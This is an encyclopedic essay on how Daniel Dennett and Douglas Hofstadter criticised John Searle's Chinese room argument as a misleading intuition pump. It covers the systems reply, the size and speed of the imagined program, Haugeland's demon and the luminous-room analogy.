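# Dennett and Hofstadter's criticism of the Chinese room as a misleading intuition pump

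## Searle's Chinese room and the first replies by Dennett and Hofstadter

The Chinese room is a thought experiment that the American philosopher John Searle (1932–2025) published in 1980 to show that a computer cannot understand language merely by running a program. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a closed room and answers Chinese questions by following written rules for handling the symbols. The answers pass for a native speaker's, but the person still understands no Chinese. Searle concluded that a computer following the same rules would not understand Chinese either.

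The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), were among the first to object in print. They thought the story was misleading because Searle had left out most of what matters about a program able to converse in Chinese. In their view, his conclusion looks obvious only because of that omission.

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) used the Chinese room to argue against a view he called "strong AI". On this view, a computer with the right program literally has a mind and understands things, and the program also explains how people understand them. Searle did not object to "weak AI", which treats the computer as a useful tool for testing ideas about the mind.

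Searle's immediate target was the work of Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale, who had written programs that answered questions about short stories. In Searle's example, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, people answer no, although the story never mentions it. Schank's program could also answer no, because its programmers had given it a "script", a representation of what people generally know about restaurants. Enthusiasts said that the program understood the story.

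Searle proposed to test this by imagining that his own mind worked the way the program does. He is locked in a room with a large batch of Chinese writing, which is just squiggles to him. He is not even confident that he could tell it from Japanese. He then receives a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first. A third batch comes with more English rules, which tell him which Chinese symbols to hand back in response to the ones he receives. He identifies the symbols only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call the symbols he hands back answers, and they call the English rules the program.

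The same people also give him stories and questions in English, which he answers by understanding them. After a while he gets so good at following the rules, and the programmers at writing them, that a reader outside finds the Chinese answers as good as the English ones.

Searle's phrase "after a while" skips over a large improvement in the program. Schank's programs could handle simple stories about restaurants. A program whose answers nobody could tell from a native speaker's would pass the Turing test, which a machine passes if its written conversation cannot be told from a person's. Nobody in 1980 had anything close to such a program. Searle needed it because he wanted a conclusion about every possible program. He wrote that his argument did not depend on the details of Schank's work and would apply equally to any other computer simulation of human thinking.

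Put as briefly as possible, the argument runs:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program that gives an understanding of Chinese to whatever runs it.
2. Searle could run that program and understand no Chinese.
3. So strong AI is false.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to dispute a premise. Searle thought the second premise was obvious from the story. Of Schank's machine, he wrote that "in the Chinese case the computer is me" and that a computer that is not Searle has nothing he lacks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* quotes his 1999 restatement that no computer, considered just as a computer, has anything the man in the room does not have.

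In this dispute, *syntax* is the form of symbols and the rules for handling them, and *semantics* is what the symbols mean. The operator (the person in the room who carries out the program's steps) has all the syntax but, Searle says, no semantics. He later based a more formal argument with three premises on this contrast. *Intentionality* is the property of being about something, and has no special connection to intending. In *Intentionality*, Dennett and Haugeland explain that a belief can be about an iceberg, but an iceberg is not about anything. For Searle, *understanding* a Chinese story takes intentionality because the reader's thoughts have to be about restaurants and hamburgers, whereas the operator's thoughts are about squiggles.

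Searle also tried to answer an objection to his use of the word "understand". Critics had told him that understanding comes in degrees and kinds, and that whether somebody understands something is often a matter for decision. He agreed but thought this irrelevant. He understood English well, French less well, German even less, and Chinese not at all. He needed only clear cases of understanding and of not understanding, and he classed the computer with his adding machine, which he said understood nothing.

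### The systems reply

Before Searle, others had imagined people doing a computer's work. In 1948 Alan Turing described a "paper machine", a chess program written out in English for a person to follow with pencil and paper. That person need not know how to play chess, or even that the symbols are chess moves. Anatoly Mickevich published a story in 1961 in which 1,400 mathematics students fill a stadium, pass binary numbers to their neighbours for four hours, and learn the next day that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese. In 1978 Dennett reported a similar case from a talk by Lawrence Davis, in which offices full of people run a giant robot that, on some theories of pain, would really be in pain.

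Someone watching the paper machine's moves from outside would say they were seeing a decent game of chess. One natural view is that the whole arrangement of person, instructions and paper is playing it, since the person with the pencil isn't, at least not knowingly.

That answer, applied to the Chinese room, is the systems reply. Searle had tried his example out on AI researchers before publishing it, and he listed this reply first among the objections he had met. According to this reply, the operator is only one part of a larger system, which also includes the ledger of rules, the scratch paper for calculations, and the stored sets of Chinese symbols, and this system understands the story even though the operator does not. The reply is an objection to the second premise of the short argument, because if the whole system runs the program, the operator's ignorance is irrelevant.

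Searle answered by supposing that the operator memorises the ledger and the symbols and does all the calculations in his head, so that he can leave the room and work outdoors. The whole system is then inside the operator. Searle says that the operator still understands no Chinese, and so neither does the system, because it is just a part of him. Critics later asked whether anybody could memorise such a program.

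That last step is questionable, because something false of a whole man can be true of a part of him. For example, a man's heart may weigh 300 grams even though the man does not. So a defender can say that the man now contains two largely separate systems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese.

Searle anticipated this and replied that the two systems are not remotely alike. The English system knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese system knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". The only reason to credit the Chinese system with understanding, he argued, is that it passes the Turing test by producing the right answers. He accused the systems reply of begging the question, because the dispute was about whether passing the test is enough. He added that if an input, an output and a program in between were enough for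 a mind, all sorts of things would have one, including his stomach, which could also be described as processing information.

Searle's stomach example is a fair challenge to anyone who thinks that *any* program is enough for understanding. It is a weaker challenge to someone who thinks that only a very special program would be enough, since a stomach cannot answer questions about restaurants. Searle's charge that the systems reply begs the question can also be made against him. When he says that the Chinese system knows only which squiggle follows which, he is describing it from the operator's point of view, and defenders of the systems reply dispute that this is the right point of view to take.

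Searle said he felt embarrassed to answer the reply at all, because he could hardly imagine anyone outside the grip of an ideology believing that a person together with "bits of paper" might understand Chinese. Dennett and Hofstadter later focused heavily on that phrase in their criticism.

### The commentaries of 1980

*The Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published Searle's article with 27 short commentaries, followed by his responses. Not all of the commentators were hostile, but Dennett and Hofstadter were.

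In *The milk of human intentionality*, Dennett (1980) separated Searle's arguments from Searle's positive view of the mind. He thought the positive view was a useful challenge to AI, but he called the arguments sophistry, meaning clever reasoning that misleads. Two years later, in a letter to The New York Review of Books, he acknowledged using the word and remarked that he and Hofstadter had since been more charitable.

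Dennett introduced the term "intuition pump" for Searle's thought experiment, defining it as "a device for provoking a family of intuitions" by running variations on one basic story. Searle's article does use such variations. When somebody objects that the system understands, Searle changes the story so that the man has memorised the system, and invites the reader to feel the same certainty again. Dennett complained that Searle relied almost entirely on "ill-gotten gains", intuitions that favoured Searle because he had presented the cases misleadingly.

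Dennett also maintained that he, not his brain, understands English. He and Searle soon argued over an analogy, whether a person or their stomach digests pizza.

The title of Dennett's commentary, "The Milk of Human Intentionality", plays on Shakespeare's "milk of human kindness" because Searle writes about intentionality as if the brain secreted it. No behaviour, however good, would persuade Searle that a programmed machine had intentionality. Dennett suggested that the missing ingredient Searle was really after was the inner point of view of a conscious agent, or what it is like to know what one's words mean.

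Dennett's guess looks like a good one. Searle's 1980 argument is about understanding and has no premise about consciousness. Thirty years later, though, Searle described it as proof that running a program is not enough for "consciousness or intentionality". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the original argument does not directly support this shift, and that someone who distinguishes the two could hold that a program produces understanding without producing consciousness. If Dennett was right, part of the story's persuasiveness comes from the reader imagining being the operator and finding no feeling of understanding.

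Hofstadter's commentary, *Reductionism and religion*, is much angrier. He called Searle's article a "religious diatribe" disguised as a scientific argument, and found it as annoying as a 1961 paper in which the philosopher J. R. Lucas used Gödel's theorem to argue that minds are not machines.

Despite the abuse, Hofstadter had some sympathy with Searle. He said that he too found it hard to see how an "I" could come out of cells and atoms. But nerve cells do produce a mind, absurd as that seems, and Searle accepts this. Yet when Searle imagines the same organisation built out of water pipes, he dismisses the idea that the pipes could understand anything as obviously absurd. Hofstadter argued that the apparent absurdity is no more evidence against the pipes than against the neurons. He thought "intentionality" was Searle's name for the soul, which is why Hofstadter's title includes the word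 "religion".

This argument makes the feeling of absurdity weaker evidence, and Searle had relied heavily on that feeling. It does not show that water pipes would understand, since Searle can say that neurons have some property that pipes lack. Hofstadter mentioned in passing that Searle had also badly misrepresented how complex such a system of pipes would have to be.

### What is wrong with an intuition pump?

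Intuition pumps are not necessarily bad, and Dennett said in his 1980 commentary on Searle that he loved to use them. In an interview printed in Brockman (1996), *Chapter 10 "Intuition Pumps"*, he said that he had coined the term and that "its first use was derogatory". In his 2013 book *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking*, he protested that people had been wrong to hear the term as a put-down, since some pumps are excellent, some dubious, and "only a few are downright deceptive". The two later statements are compatible if the insult was what he said about Searle's pump, not the term itself, and the 1980 passage reads that way.

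Dennett credited Hofstadter with a way to test intuition pumps. While they were putting together a book, Hofstadter suggested treating a thought experiment as a device with many settings and turning "all the knobs" to see whether it still produces the same intuition when the details change.

Dennett counted Plato's cave and Descartes's evil demon as intuition pumps. He admired the famous ones but thought none of them was a sound argument for anything. His own are of the same kind. In one, which *The Art and Science of Intuition Pumping* reproduces from the 2013 book, a small child says "Daddy is a doctor", and Dennett asks whether she understands what she has said. She may know that doctors help sick people but have no idea that someone could be a fake doctor. Dennett wants the reader to conclude that understanding comes in degrees, with no natural point at which it becomes complete. The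 story still works when many of its details are changed, such as when "father" is the word in question instead of "doctor". It also bears on Searle, who accepted that understanding comes in degrees but held that the computer has none.

Some readers still find the label loaded. A reviewer of Dennett's *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking* in Times Higher Education suspected that calling something an *intuition* pump hints that it delivers little more than hunches. This complaint has some merit, since Searle did offer an argument with premises, and calling it an intuition pump does not refute it. But the second premise, that he could run the program and there would be no understanding of Chinese, depends on the story for support, so it matters how the story produces its effect.

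Dennett charges that Searle left out the details on which his conclusion depends, so that his story, in the words of the 2013 book, "persuades by clouding our imagination". Every thought experiment leaves things out, but Galileo could ignore friction because his point about motion did not depend on it. To support the charge, Dennett and Hofstadter had to say what Searle had left out and show that the intuition weakens when those details are included.

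Dennett and Hofstadter first criticized the Chinese room at length in *The Mind's I* (1981), an anthology that reprints Searle's article with a reply. Dennett returned to it in "Fast Thinking", a chapter of *The Intentional Stance* (1987), and in *Consciousness Explained* (1991).

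## The Mind's I on the size of the program and the choice of viewpoint

In *The Mind's I*, Dennett and Hofstadter followed Searle's article with a commentary, headed "Reflections", that does not attempt a full rebuttal. It bears Hofstadter's initials, though Dennett later defended it as the work of both. They mainly objected that Searle makes it seem sensible to imagine a person working through a Chinese-speaking program by hand. They thought a reader who accepts this picture has already overlooked an enormous difference in complexity between the program and the person running it.

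### From Schank's program to one that passes the Turing test

A person could work through Schank's restaurant program by hand in days or months of tedious work. When Searle moves on to a program that passes the Turing test, the reader still pictures the same man following the same kind of rules, and feels the same lack of understanding. Dennett and Hofstadter compared Searle to a magician who distracts the audience at the right moment.

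Searle had not hidden the change, but he did not redescribe the room to fit the better program. The philosopher David Cole later supplied some of the missing description, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. People who are free to ask anything will ask the room how tall it is, what it had for breakfast and what it thinks of Mao. A restaurant script can't answer these questions. The program needs something that functions as a life history and a set of opinions. The operator supplies none of this, and he may never have thought about Mao himself.

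Cole concluded that if running the program creates any understanding of Chinese, that understanding belongs to somebody other than the operator. Searle could accept this conditional and add that the "somebody" is a character the programmers made up. Even so, Cole's questions give a much better idea of what the rule book would have to contain than Searle's hamburger example does.

### Memorising the program

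Dennett and Hofstadter made a similar complaint about Searle's answer to the systems reply, in which the operator memorises the rules and symbols and leaves the room. People find it hard to memorise a single paragraph. They guessed that the program would fill "millions, if not billions, of pages" with abstract symbols, and the operator would have to recall any of them instantly when he needed it. Reading a page a minute without sleep, he would take nearly two years to read a million pages once and about 1,900 years to read a billion.

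Searle reviewed *The Mind's I* for *The New York Review of Books* in April 1982. He answered that the point that nobody could memorise the program was quite true and quite irrelevant, and told readers to give the man a super memory and a super intelligence. That answer is good enough, because Searle's claim is about what would follow if somebody did memorise the program, and thought experiments often involve people with impossible abilities.

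Dennett and Hofstadter had another reason for counting the pages. They thought that a reader who kept the number in mind would realise that nearly all the understanding must lie in the symbols on paper, and practically none in the operator. Paper on a shelf understands nothing, so it is clearer to ask what the answers depend on. If another careful person replaces the operator, the answers stay the same. If somebody replaces the rule book, the answers may express different opinions or be in Korean. The operator is the only part that seems able to understand anything, yet who he is makes almost no difference to the answers. Dennett and Hofstadter called the fact that he is alive a misleading side issue.

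Memorising the pages moves them into the man's head, but his own beliefs still have no influence on what he writes in Chinese. Cole and the philosopher Ned Block later compared him to someone with multiple personalities. Searle had argued that the Chinese system would simply be the part of the English one that shuffles meaningless symbols. Dennett and Hofstadter gave an example from computing that counts against this. One computer can emulate another so exactly that its users notice no difference except speed. People using a Sigma-5 that emulates a PDP-10 deal only with a PDP-10, although the Sigma-5 carries out every step. Neither level has access to the other, just as the man cannot talk to the Chinese speaker whose answers he produces.

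They also used this idea to explain why the operator never learns Chinese. Someone who learns a second language well soon stops noticing its sounds and hears the meanings directly. Dennett and Hofstadter suggested that the new language fuses with the learner's existing concepts and changes how the learner's neurons fire. Following rules for Chinese in one's "English subsystem" would do neither. So they expected the operator to remain ignorant of Chinese whether or not the whole system understands it. If they are right, his ignorance is not evidence about whether the system understands Chinese.

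Searle had also warned that anyone who credits the Chinese system with understanding must credit his stomach with it too. Dennett and Hofstadter replied that people can read anything into anything if they can invent the code afterwards. With the right code, *Hamlet* contains a Brandenburg concerto, and the holes in a Swiss cheese contain the history of the United States. They required a code that stays constant over time and denied that any such code would reveal a self-updating system of representations in a liver or a car engine. This is a reasonable way to exclude stomachs, but it does not establish understanding, because Searle denied in his review that a computer's symbols represent anything to the computer.

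### Five knobs and two points of view

Dennett and Hofstadter regarded the Chinese room as one of a large family of thought experiments about simulating a mind. They followed Hofstadter's advice to turn all the knobs and found about five that mattered. The table gives their settings for Searle's room and for a story by the philosopher John Haugeland, another of the 1980 commentators. The "demon" is whoever or whatever carries out the steps, and in Searle's story it is the operator.

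| Knob | Searle's room | Haugeland's brain |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Paper and symbols | Neurons and chemicals |
| Level of detail | Concepts and ideas | Firing of neurons |
| Physical size | A room | A brain |
| Size and nature of the demon | A human being | A tiny creature |
| Speed of the demon | One operation every few seconds | Fast enough to keep up with the neurons |

Many other settings are possible. The simulation could be made of water pipes, or of toilet paper and stones, and it might all fit inside a thimble.

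Dennett and Hofstadter supposed that the simulated Chinese speaker is a woman and the operator is a man. When asked in Chinese whether she understands, the woman says she does, but the man, when asked in English, says he understands nothing. Searle insists that the reader believe the man and disregard the woman, which amounts to saying that the room contains only one point of view.

Dennett and Hofstadter thought that identifying with the operator seems natural because of the thought experiment's "knob settings", the details that could have been chosen differently. The operator is about our size, speaks our language and works at about our speed. It is much harder to identify with a woman whose answers arrive once a century in symbols we cannot read.

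This explains why readers side with the operator, but they could still be right to do so. The woman's word is also weak evidence by itself, since a program good enough to pass the Turing test would output "yes" whether or not anybody understood. In a 1995 exchange in The New York Review of Books, Searle said that the operator does not understand Chinese at all, consciously or unconsciously. But the operator can report only what he is conscious of, so his viewpoint is a rather poor guide even to his own understanding.

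Cole described a case where the viewpoint of the parts leads to the wrong answer. He imagined that each of his own neurons is conscious and knows what it is doing, such as squirting chemicals at its neighbours. These neurons would find it implausible that their joint activity produces a mind that understands English, because none of them understands it. They would be wrong, since Cole understands English. The operator's conviction that nothing around him understands Chinese closely resembles the neurons' conviction, although the case does not show that a room full of paper understands Chinese.

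### Haugeland's demon

In Haugeland's story, as Dennett and Hofstadter tell it, a woman's neurons can no longer send chemical signals to one another. A tiny demon lives in her brain, and whenever a neuron would have released its chemicals, he tickles the next neuron with exactly the same effect. He is fast enough to keep up, so her brain works just as a healthy one would. Haugeland asked whether she still understands.

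Searle said that she does. He argued that her neurons still have "the right causal powers", his phrase for whatever in brains produces mental states, and only need some help from the demon. He added that needing somebody to wake him in the morning by massaging his head would not show that his brain lacks the capacity for consciousness.

This answer surprised and pleased Dennett and Hofstadter. Even if the demon shouts that the woman is a mere puppet and that he causes her every action, Searle ignores him and listens to her, which is the opposite of what he did in the Chinese room. Dennett and Hofstadter matched the two stories part by part. The synapses, where one neuron passes signals to the next, correspond to the bits of paper, the overall configuration of the woman's brain to the program, and tickling a synapse to writing a squiggle.

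They then turned the knobs for size and speed, enlarging the woman's brain to the size of the Earth so that an ordinary human being could do the demon's job at an ordinary pace. The gap at a typical synapse, about 20 billionths of a metre wide in a real brain, would then be nearly two metres across. The neurons would still have the same connections and affect each other in the same order. Dennett and Hofstadter declined to guess whether Searle would now side with the woman or the demon, and said only that if it was compelling to listen to the woman before, it should be compelling now.

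Searle seems to have no reason to change his verdict, since he never made a mind's existence depend on the size of its brain or the speed of its operations. Yet the Earth-sized brain feels much less like a woman who understands Chinese. Gottfried Leibniz relied on a similar feeling when he imagined enlarging a thinking machine until a visitor could walk into it as into a mill. The visitor would see parts pushing one another and nothing to explain a perception, so Leibniz concluded that no machine could perceive. Searle cannot accept this conclusion, because he holds that the brain is a machine that thinks. He ought to conclude instead that the feeling is unreliable when the machine is large enough to walk around in.

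In his review, Searle discussed only the small, fast demon. He called it "utterly confused" to think that his answer committed him to the systems reply. He argued that the woman understands because the demon restores the specific powers of a human brain, whereas supporters of the systems reply say that a system made of any material could have mental states. His position is consistent. Even after Dennett and Hofstadter have adjusted the size and speed, the giant brain is made of neurons and the room's contents are still paper, so Searle can say that the material makes the difference without endorsing the systems reply.

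But Haugeland's case does weaken Searle's original argument. The demon in it understands no Chinese, but by Searle's own account there is still understanding. So the operator's ignorance is not enough to show that nothing in the room understands. Searle also needs the claim that the paper and rules lack the powers that neurons have. He wrote in the review that the Chinese room argument itself establishes that programs alone can never produce mental states, but it cannot prove that claim if he has to assume it for the argument to work.

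The brain's material can also be changed gradually. Dennett and Hofstadter quoted a commentary by Zenon Pylyshyn, who imagined computer chips replacing the cells of someone's brain, each with the same inputs and outputs as the cell it replaces. Pylyshyn suggested that, on Searle's view, the person would keep talking as before but eventually stop meaning anything by it. In a version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a patient named Otto receives artificial neurons, first one and then more, that Searle operates by radio from the Chinese room. Nobody else notices a difference, and it is unclear whether or when Otto would.

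Searle allows that something with a different chemistry from ours could have a mind, provided it can cause what the brain causes. He could therefore say that whether Otto keeps his mind depends on what the artificial neurons can cause. Dennett and Hofstadter complained that he gives no clear way to tell when the meaning has gone.

### "A few slips of paper"

In the review, Searle also accused Dennett and Hofstadter of fabricating a quotation that reversed his meaning and then basing their argument on it. They had quoted him as saying that the system includes "a few slips of paper", when he had written "bits of paper", and they repeated the mistake five times. In June 1982 The New York Review of Books published a letter from Dennett, who apologised for the error, called it inadvertent and said that later printings would correct it. He denied that anything else in the "Reflections" needed to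 change.

Both sides cared about the wording because it affected how big the program seemed. If Searle had written "a few slips", he would have shown that he had no idea how large a program he was asking readers to imagine. He protested that his statement of the systems reply made clear that the program would take up a very large number of bits of paper. He had mentioned a large ledger and whole data banks of symbols, so the misquotation was unfair to him.

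Dennett's point still holds after the correction, because he was objecting to the phrase's effect on readers, and "bits of paper" also makes the program sound small. A person together with some bits of paper does not sound very different from a person alone. Dennett suggested replacing the bits of paper with "the Library of Congress with its attendant staff", which makes the combination sound more like a system that might have powers none of its parts has.

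Searle replied that even a system as big as the Library of Congress has no way of attaching meaning to its symbols, because the whole system, like the operator, has syntax but no semantics. If syntax can never produce semantics, then the size of the program is irrelevant, as Searle says. But he relies on the Chinese room to convince people that syntax can't produce semantics, so he cannot assume it when answering critics who object that the story is convincing only because it makes the program seem small.

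Dennett wrote only that the larger system "just might" have interesting powers. Searle complained that no supporter of the systems reply had even begun to show how a system of any size could attach meaning to symbols. This is largely fair as a criticism of the "Reflections". Dennett and Hofstadter gave reasons to distrust the intuition that the room understands nothing, but they gave no comparable account of how it could understand something.

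Enlarging the room does not change everyone's mind. The physicist Roger Penrose imagined a version in which the inhabitants of India do the processing, and still found it very implausible that any understanding would result. The inventor Ray Kurzweil imagined a hundred trillion people simulating a Chinese speaker's brain, and thought it would certainly be correct to say that the system knows Chinese.

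### Who digests the pizza?

In his letter, Dennett quoted a private letter in which Searle told him that Dennett and Hofstadter were still missing the point. Searle wrote that however big the program was, all the paper in the world would add nothing to the neurophysiological powers of the man's brain. Dennett answered that nobody had said it would. Supporters of the systems reply claim that the whole system has the power to understand Chinese, not that it passes this power on to the man.

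Dennett had claimed that he, not his brain, understands English. Searle had replied that this was as implausible as saying "I digest pizza; my stomach and digestive tract don't". Dennett now answered that much depends on the verb. People do say that a stomach digests pizza, but not that it *eats* pizza, and it would be foolish to search inside a person for the part that *enjoys* pizza. Dennett thought it was a similar mistake to deny that a system understands Chinese because none of its parts does.

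The example of enjoying pizza shows that a whole can do something none of its parts can do. It does not show that understanding is more like enjoying than like digesting, and Searle thinks that his brain does understand English. But Dennett's objection requires only that understanding *might* belong to the whole alone, because then the operator's failure to understand does not settle whether the system understands.

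Searle replied that he had never denied this. He accepted that a system can have properties its parts lack, and gave the example of water, which is liquid because of how its molecules behave. He said his objection was instead that neither the man nor the whole system has any way of attaching meaning to the symbols. Yet in the same reply he repeated his argument about memorising the program, in which he still infers what the system lacks from what the man lacks.

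## Dennett on speed and complexity

The operator in Searle's room works at the pace of a person with a pencil, and speed was one of the features of the thought experiment that Dennett and Hofstadter varied in *The Mind's I*. Critics have made two claims about this slowness. The first is that it distorts our verdict, because the room may understand Chinese, but so slowly that nobody would recognise it as understanding. The second is that the room has no mind because it is so slow, although a fast computer running the same program might have one.

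Critics who think a mind needs speed can agree with Searle that the room understands nothing, while those who think slowness distorts our judgment suspect he is wrong about the room too. If either claim is true, Searle can't draw conclusions about fast computers from people's intuitions about a slow man.

### Two machines with one program

In *Fast Thinking*, Dennett (1987) argued that a mind needs speed. He described two machines that run the same program, one about a million times slower than the other. The slow one could be made of beer cans tied with string, an example he borrowed from Searle. Given the same input, both machines eventually produce the same output, so in one sense they have the same abilities. But only the fast machine could guide a body through the real world. If the fast machine needs one second to decide to step out of the way of a car, the slow one needs more than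 eleven days.

Dennett called the abilities that the slow machine lacks "control powers", and thought them a good enough reason to say that the fast machine literally has a mind and the slow one doesn't. He thought speed matters relative to a machine's surroundings, not because anything mysterious happens above a certain speed. In a sufficiently slow world, the beer cans would be fast enough.

The short version of Searle's argument assumes that, if strong AI is true, some program gives an understanding of Chinese to whatever runs it. Dennett restates strong AI as the weaker claim that a computer with the right program has a mind if it is also fast enough to work with a body's senses and limbs. A man with a pencil is not fast enough, so this claim could be true even if running the program by hand produced no understanding.

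Speed clearly matters to an animal escaping from predators, but less clearly to understanding a story. Suppose some beer-can machines exchange letters only with one another, in a world as slow as they are. Their replies are never late, so by Dennett's standard they have minds. By the same standard, they would no longer have minds if they were moved to our world, although nothing inside them had changed. It is strange for a machine's understanding of a sentence to depend on the speed of its surroundings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly argues that meeting aliens who think a thousand times faster than we do would not show that we had failed to understand our own languages.

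In *Computation and Consciousness*, the philosopher Maudlin (1989) imagined an extremely slow computer that carries out one step every thousand years and spends the other 999 years in pieces, with its parts scattered far apart. A computation might take billions of years on this machine, but it would be the same computation, because a program specifies the order of its steps, not their timing. So anyone who thinks that running a certain program is enough for having a toothache must accept that this machine would have one if it ran that program. Maudlin found this "exceedingly odd" but saw no way to turn that reaction into a rational objection.

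Maudlin was not trying to defend conscious computers, since the rest of his paper argues that no program is enough for consciousness. He does not mention Dennett here, but the two disagree about whether slowness can rule out a mind. Dennett can reply that he never thought the program was enough without the speed. He then needs a reason for requiring speed, and his reason is that a slow machine cannot control a body. This explains why the machine would be useless, but it rules out a mind only if having a mind consists in being able to control a body well. Dennett, unlike Searle, believed something close to that.

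### Why the right program might need a brain

Dennett's interest in speed led him to suggest that only an organic brain may be able to run the right program fast enough, which sounds like Searle's own view. He reasoned that a brain could in principle be two-dimensional, because signals whose paths cross could take turns, like cars at traffic lights, but the waiting would make it slow. So a fast intelligence needs three dimensions. Ordinary computers of the 1980s did one thing at a time, which made them too slow at tasks such as recognising patterns. So a fast intelligence probably also needs a huge number of channels working in parallel, as the brain has.

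None of this rules out electronics, since signals travel much faster in wires than in nerves. Dennett cited an estimate by the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski that the brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, 100,000 times as many as the parallel computers of the day. He speculated that even this figure might be far too low. If each neuron uses its molecules to compute its output, a microchip might never keep up, because molecules are so much smaller. The neuroscientist Rodolfo Llinás told him that neurons can't exploit the speed of their molecules, since spreading and amplifying a molecule's signal would use up all the time gained. Dennett conceded that the argument from molecules was "inconclusive at best, and very likely forlorn". He still thought that simulating a brain in time to be useful might prove as hard as simulating the weather in time to forecast it.

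Dennett thought that perhaps no computer could be fast enough to control a body as intelligently as a brain does. Searle argued that even a computer that controlled the body perfectly would not have a mind just by running its program. He accepted that silicon chips might one day match the behaviour of a human brain in real time, but told Dennett that "control powers by themselves are irrelevant". Either claim could be expressed by saying that a computer may be unable to do what a brain does, and Dennett suspected that many of Searle's supporters had confused the two. In *Consciousness Explained*, he complained that Searle had answered "Fast Thinking" only by declaring all its points irrelevant.

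Dennett said he would bet "a considerable sum" that anything he met with the real-time cleverness of C3PO, the talkative robot in *Star Wars*, was controlled by an organic brain, either on board or at a distance. He admitted that he was not convinced his suggestion was right.

The bet now looks poor. By 2025 a single data-centre chip could perform about 10^15 simple operations a second, Sejnowski's figure for the whole brain, although Sejnowski had doubted that electronics would reach that speed. Driverless taxis were carrying passengers through city traffic. By 2026 chatbots running on such chips could discuss almost any subject without keeping people waiting. Neither is quite the robot that Dennett described, since the taxis have little ability to converse and the chatbots have no bodies. But both do in real time what he thought electronic computers might be too slow to do.

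Losing the bet would do little damage to Dennett's position. He had written that if silicon chips turned out to be fast enough, the biology of the brain would be inessential to having a mind, which is what supporters of strong AI believe. It would not damage Searle's position either, because he had already allowed that a computer might behave just as well as a person. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Paul Thagard proposed in 2013 that self-driving cars had refuted the Chinese room argument, but they are evidence against Dennett's guess about speed rather than against Searle's argument.

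### The luminous room

In *Could a Machine Think?* (1990), the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland gave an example in which slowness misleads people. It is set in the 1860s, soon after James Clerk Maxwell proposed that light consists of electromagnetic waves. A man in a dark room pumps a magnet up and down. By Maxwell's theory this produces electromagnetic waves, so the room ought to light up. It stays pitch dark, and a sceptic concludes that nobody could ever make light by moving forces around.

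The sceptic is wrong because the magnet moves too slowly, by a factor of about a million billion. It gives off waves of the same kind as light, but they are too long and too weak for human eyes to see. The sceptic might insist that frequency is irrelevant, since the room already contains everything that light needs according to Maxwell. The Churchlands report that Searle made the same argument about speed, insisting that a slow thinker should still be a real thinker.

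The Churchlands agreed with Searle that the Chinese room doesn't understand Chinese, and they expected more from machines built like the brain than from programs that follow rules for symbols. But they objected that Searle could not claim to *know* that handling symbols never produces meaning. The psychologist Steven Pinker used the example more directly in 1997, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. He thought that Searle had slowed the computations down until people no longer think of them as understanding, just as the man with the magnet slows the waves down until people no longer see them as light.

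Searle thinks that speed makes no difference to whether something understands. If Pinker is right that speed makes a large difference to whether people say it understands, then their verdict on a slow room is weak evidence, and Searle's view of speed works against his own argument. But Pinker's claim is about psychology, and some readers may feel the same about an operator who shuffles the symbols very fast. The magnet example also has an advantage over the Chinese room, because physicists have a theory of light that shows what the slow waves have in common with the fast ones, and nobody has an equally good theory of understanding.

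Searle (1990) answered the Churchlands in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, published in the same issue of *Scientific American*. He argued that magnets and symbols are too different for the comparison to work. Electromagnetic waves have physical effects, and physicists explain light in terms of them. Considered simply as symbols, 0s and 1s can only cause the next step of a running program. The computer that runs the program does have physical effects, such as giving off heat, and Searle admitted that it is logically possible for it to give off consciousness too. But that would not support strong AI, according to which the computer's physical make-up is irrelevant.

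Dennett's two machines suggest a gap in this reply. A running program is a physical process in which some events cause others in a particular order. That order can have effects in the world, such as steering a robot around a chair. Any material that is fast enough will produce these effects, though symbols in the abstract will not. Searle would say that steering around a chair is not understanding, but he would still have to show that understanding could not depend on the order of events in the same way. Pointing out that abstract symbols have no physical effects does not show this.

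### The joke about the magic lamp

In chapter 14 of *Consciousness Explained*, Dennett turned from the speed of the program to its complexity. He thought Searle's conclusion seems obvious because "people don't actually imagine the case in the detail that it requires". So he wrote part of a conversation the room might have with the judge in a Turing test.

The judge tells a joke about an Irishman who finds a magic lamp and gets three wishes. He asks for a pint of Guinness, and the glass refills itself however much he drinks. When the genie asks about his second wish, he says he'll have another one of these. The room replies that it laughed in spite of itself but finds ethnic jokes in bad taste. Asked to explain the joke, it objects that nobody should ever explain jokes, but then points out that a man with a bottomless glass has hardly any reason to want a second one. It adds that the joke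 works only if the listener stops worrying about whether magic exists. It also suggests that the Irishman might have a good reason for his second wish, since he could be planning a party too big for one glass to supply.

Dennett sketched what a program might have to do to talk like this. The judge's opening words, "Did you hear about", activate parts of the program that detect jokes, and these call up ways of dealing with fiction. By the time the magic lamp appears, the program has already given low priority to replying that there are no magic lamps. It uses scripts, like those in Schank's programs, to form expectations about how genie jokes go. The punch line upsets these expectations by bringing in the much more ordinary script for asking for seconds. Meanwhile, other parts of the program have detected that the joke makes fun of the Irish.

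The program therefore needs knowledge about the world, such as the fact that stout goes stale, and about its own responses, what the judge is likely to say next, and what each of them is trying to do. Searle never denied that a program could have all these layers, but Dennett complained that he discourages readers from thinking about them. Dennett even thought that the Chinese characters are misleading, because they suggest that the program just matches each incoming symbol with an outgoing one. The room's remarks about the joke don't match up with the judge's questions in this way.

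Dennett hoped that readers who had imagined all this structure would no longer find it obvious that nothing in the room understands the joke. Even if they were only left unsure, that would be enough for his purpose, because Searle needed the answer to be obvious. The philosopher Stephen Clark took the conversation as an attempt to prove that computers can understand. Dennett (1993) denied this in *Living on the Edge*, pointing out that Searle had introduced the imaginary program able to pass the Turing test and that he himself was only describing what such a program would have to be like.

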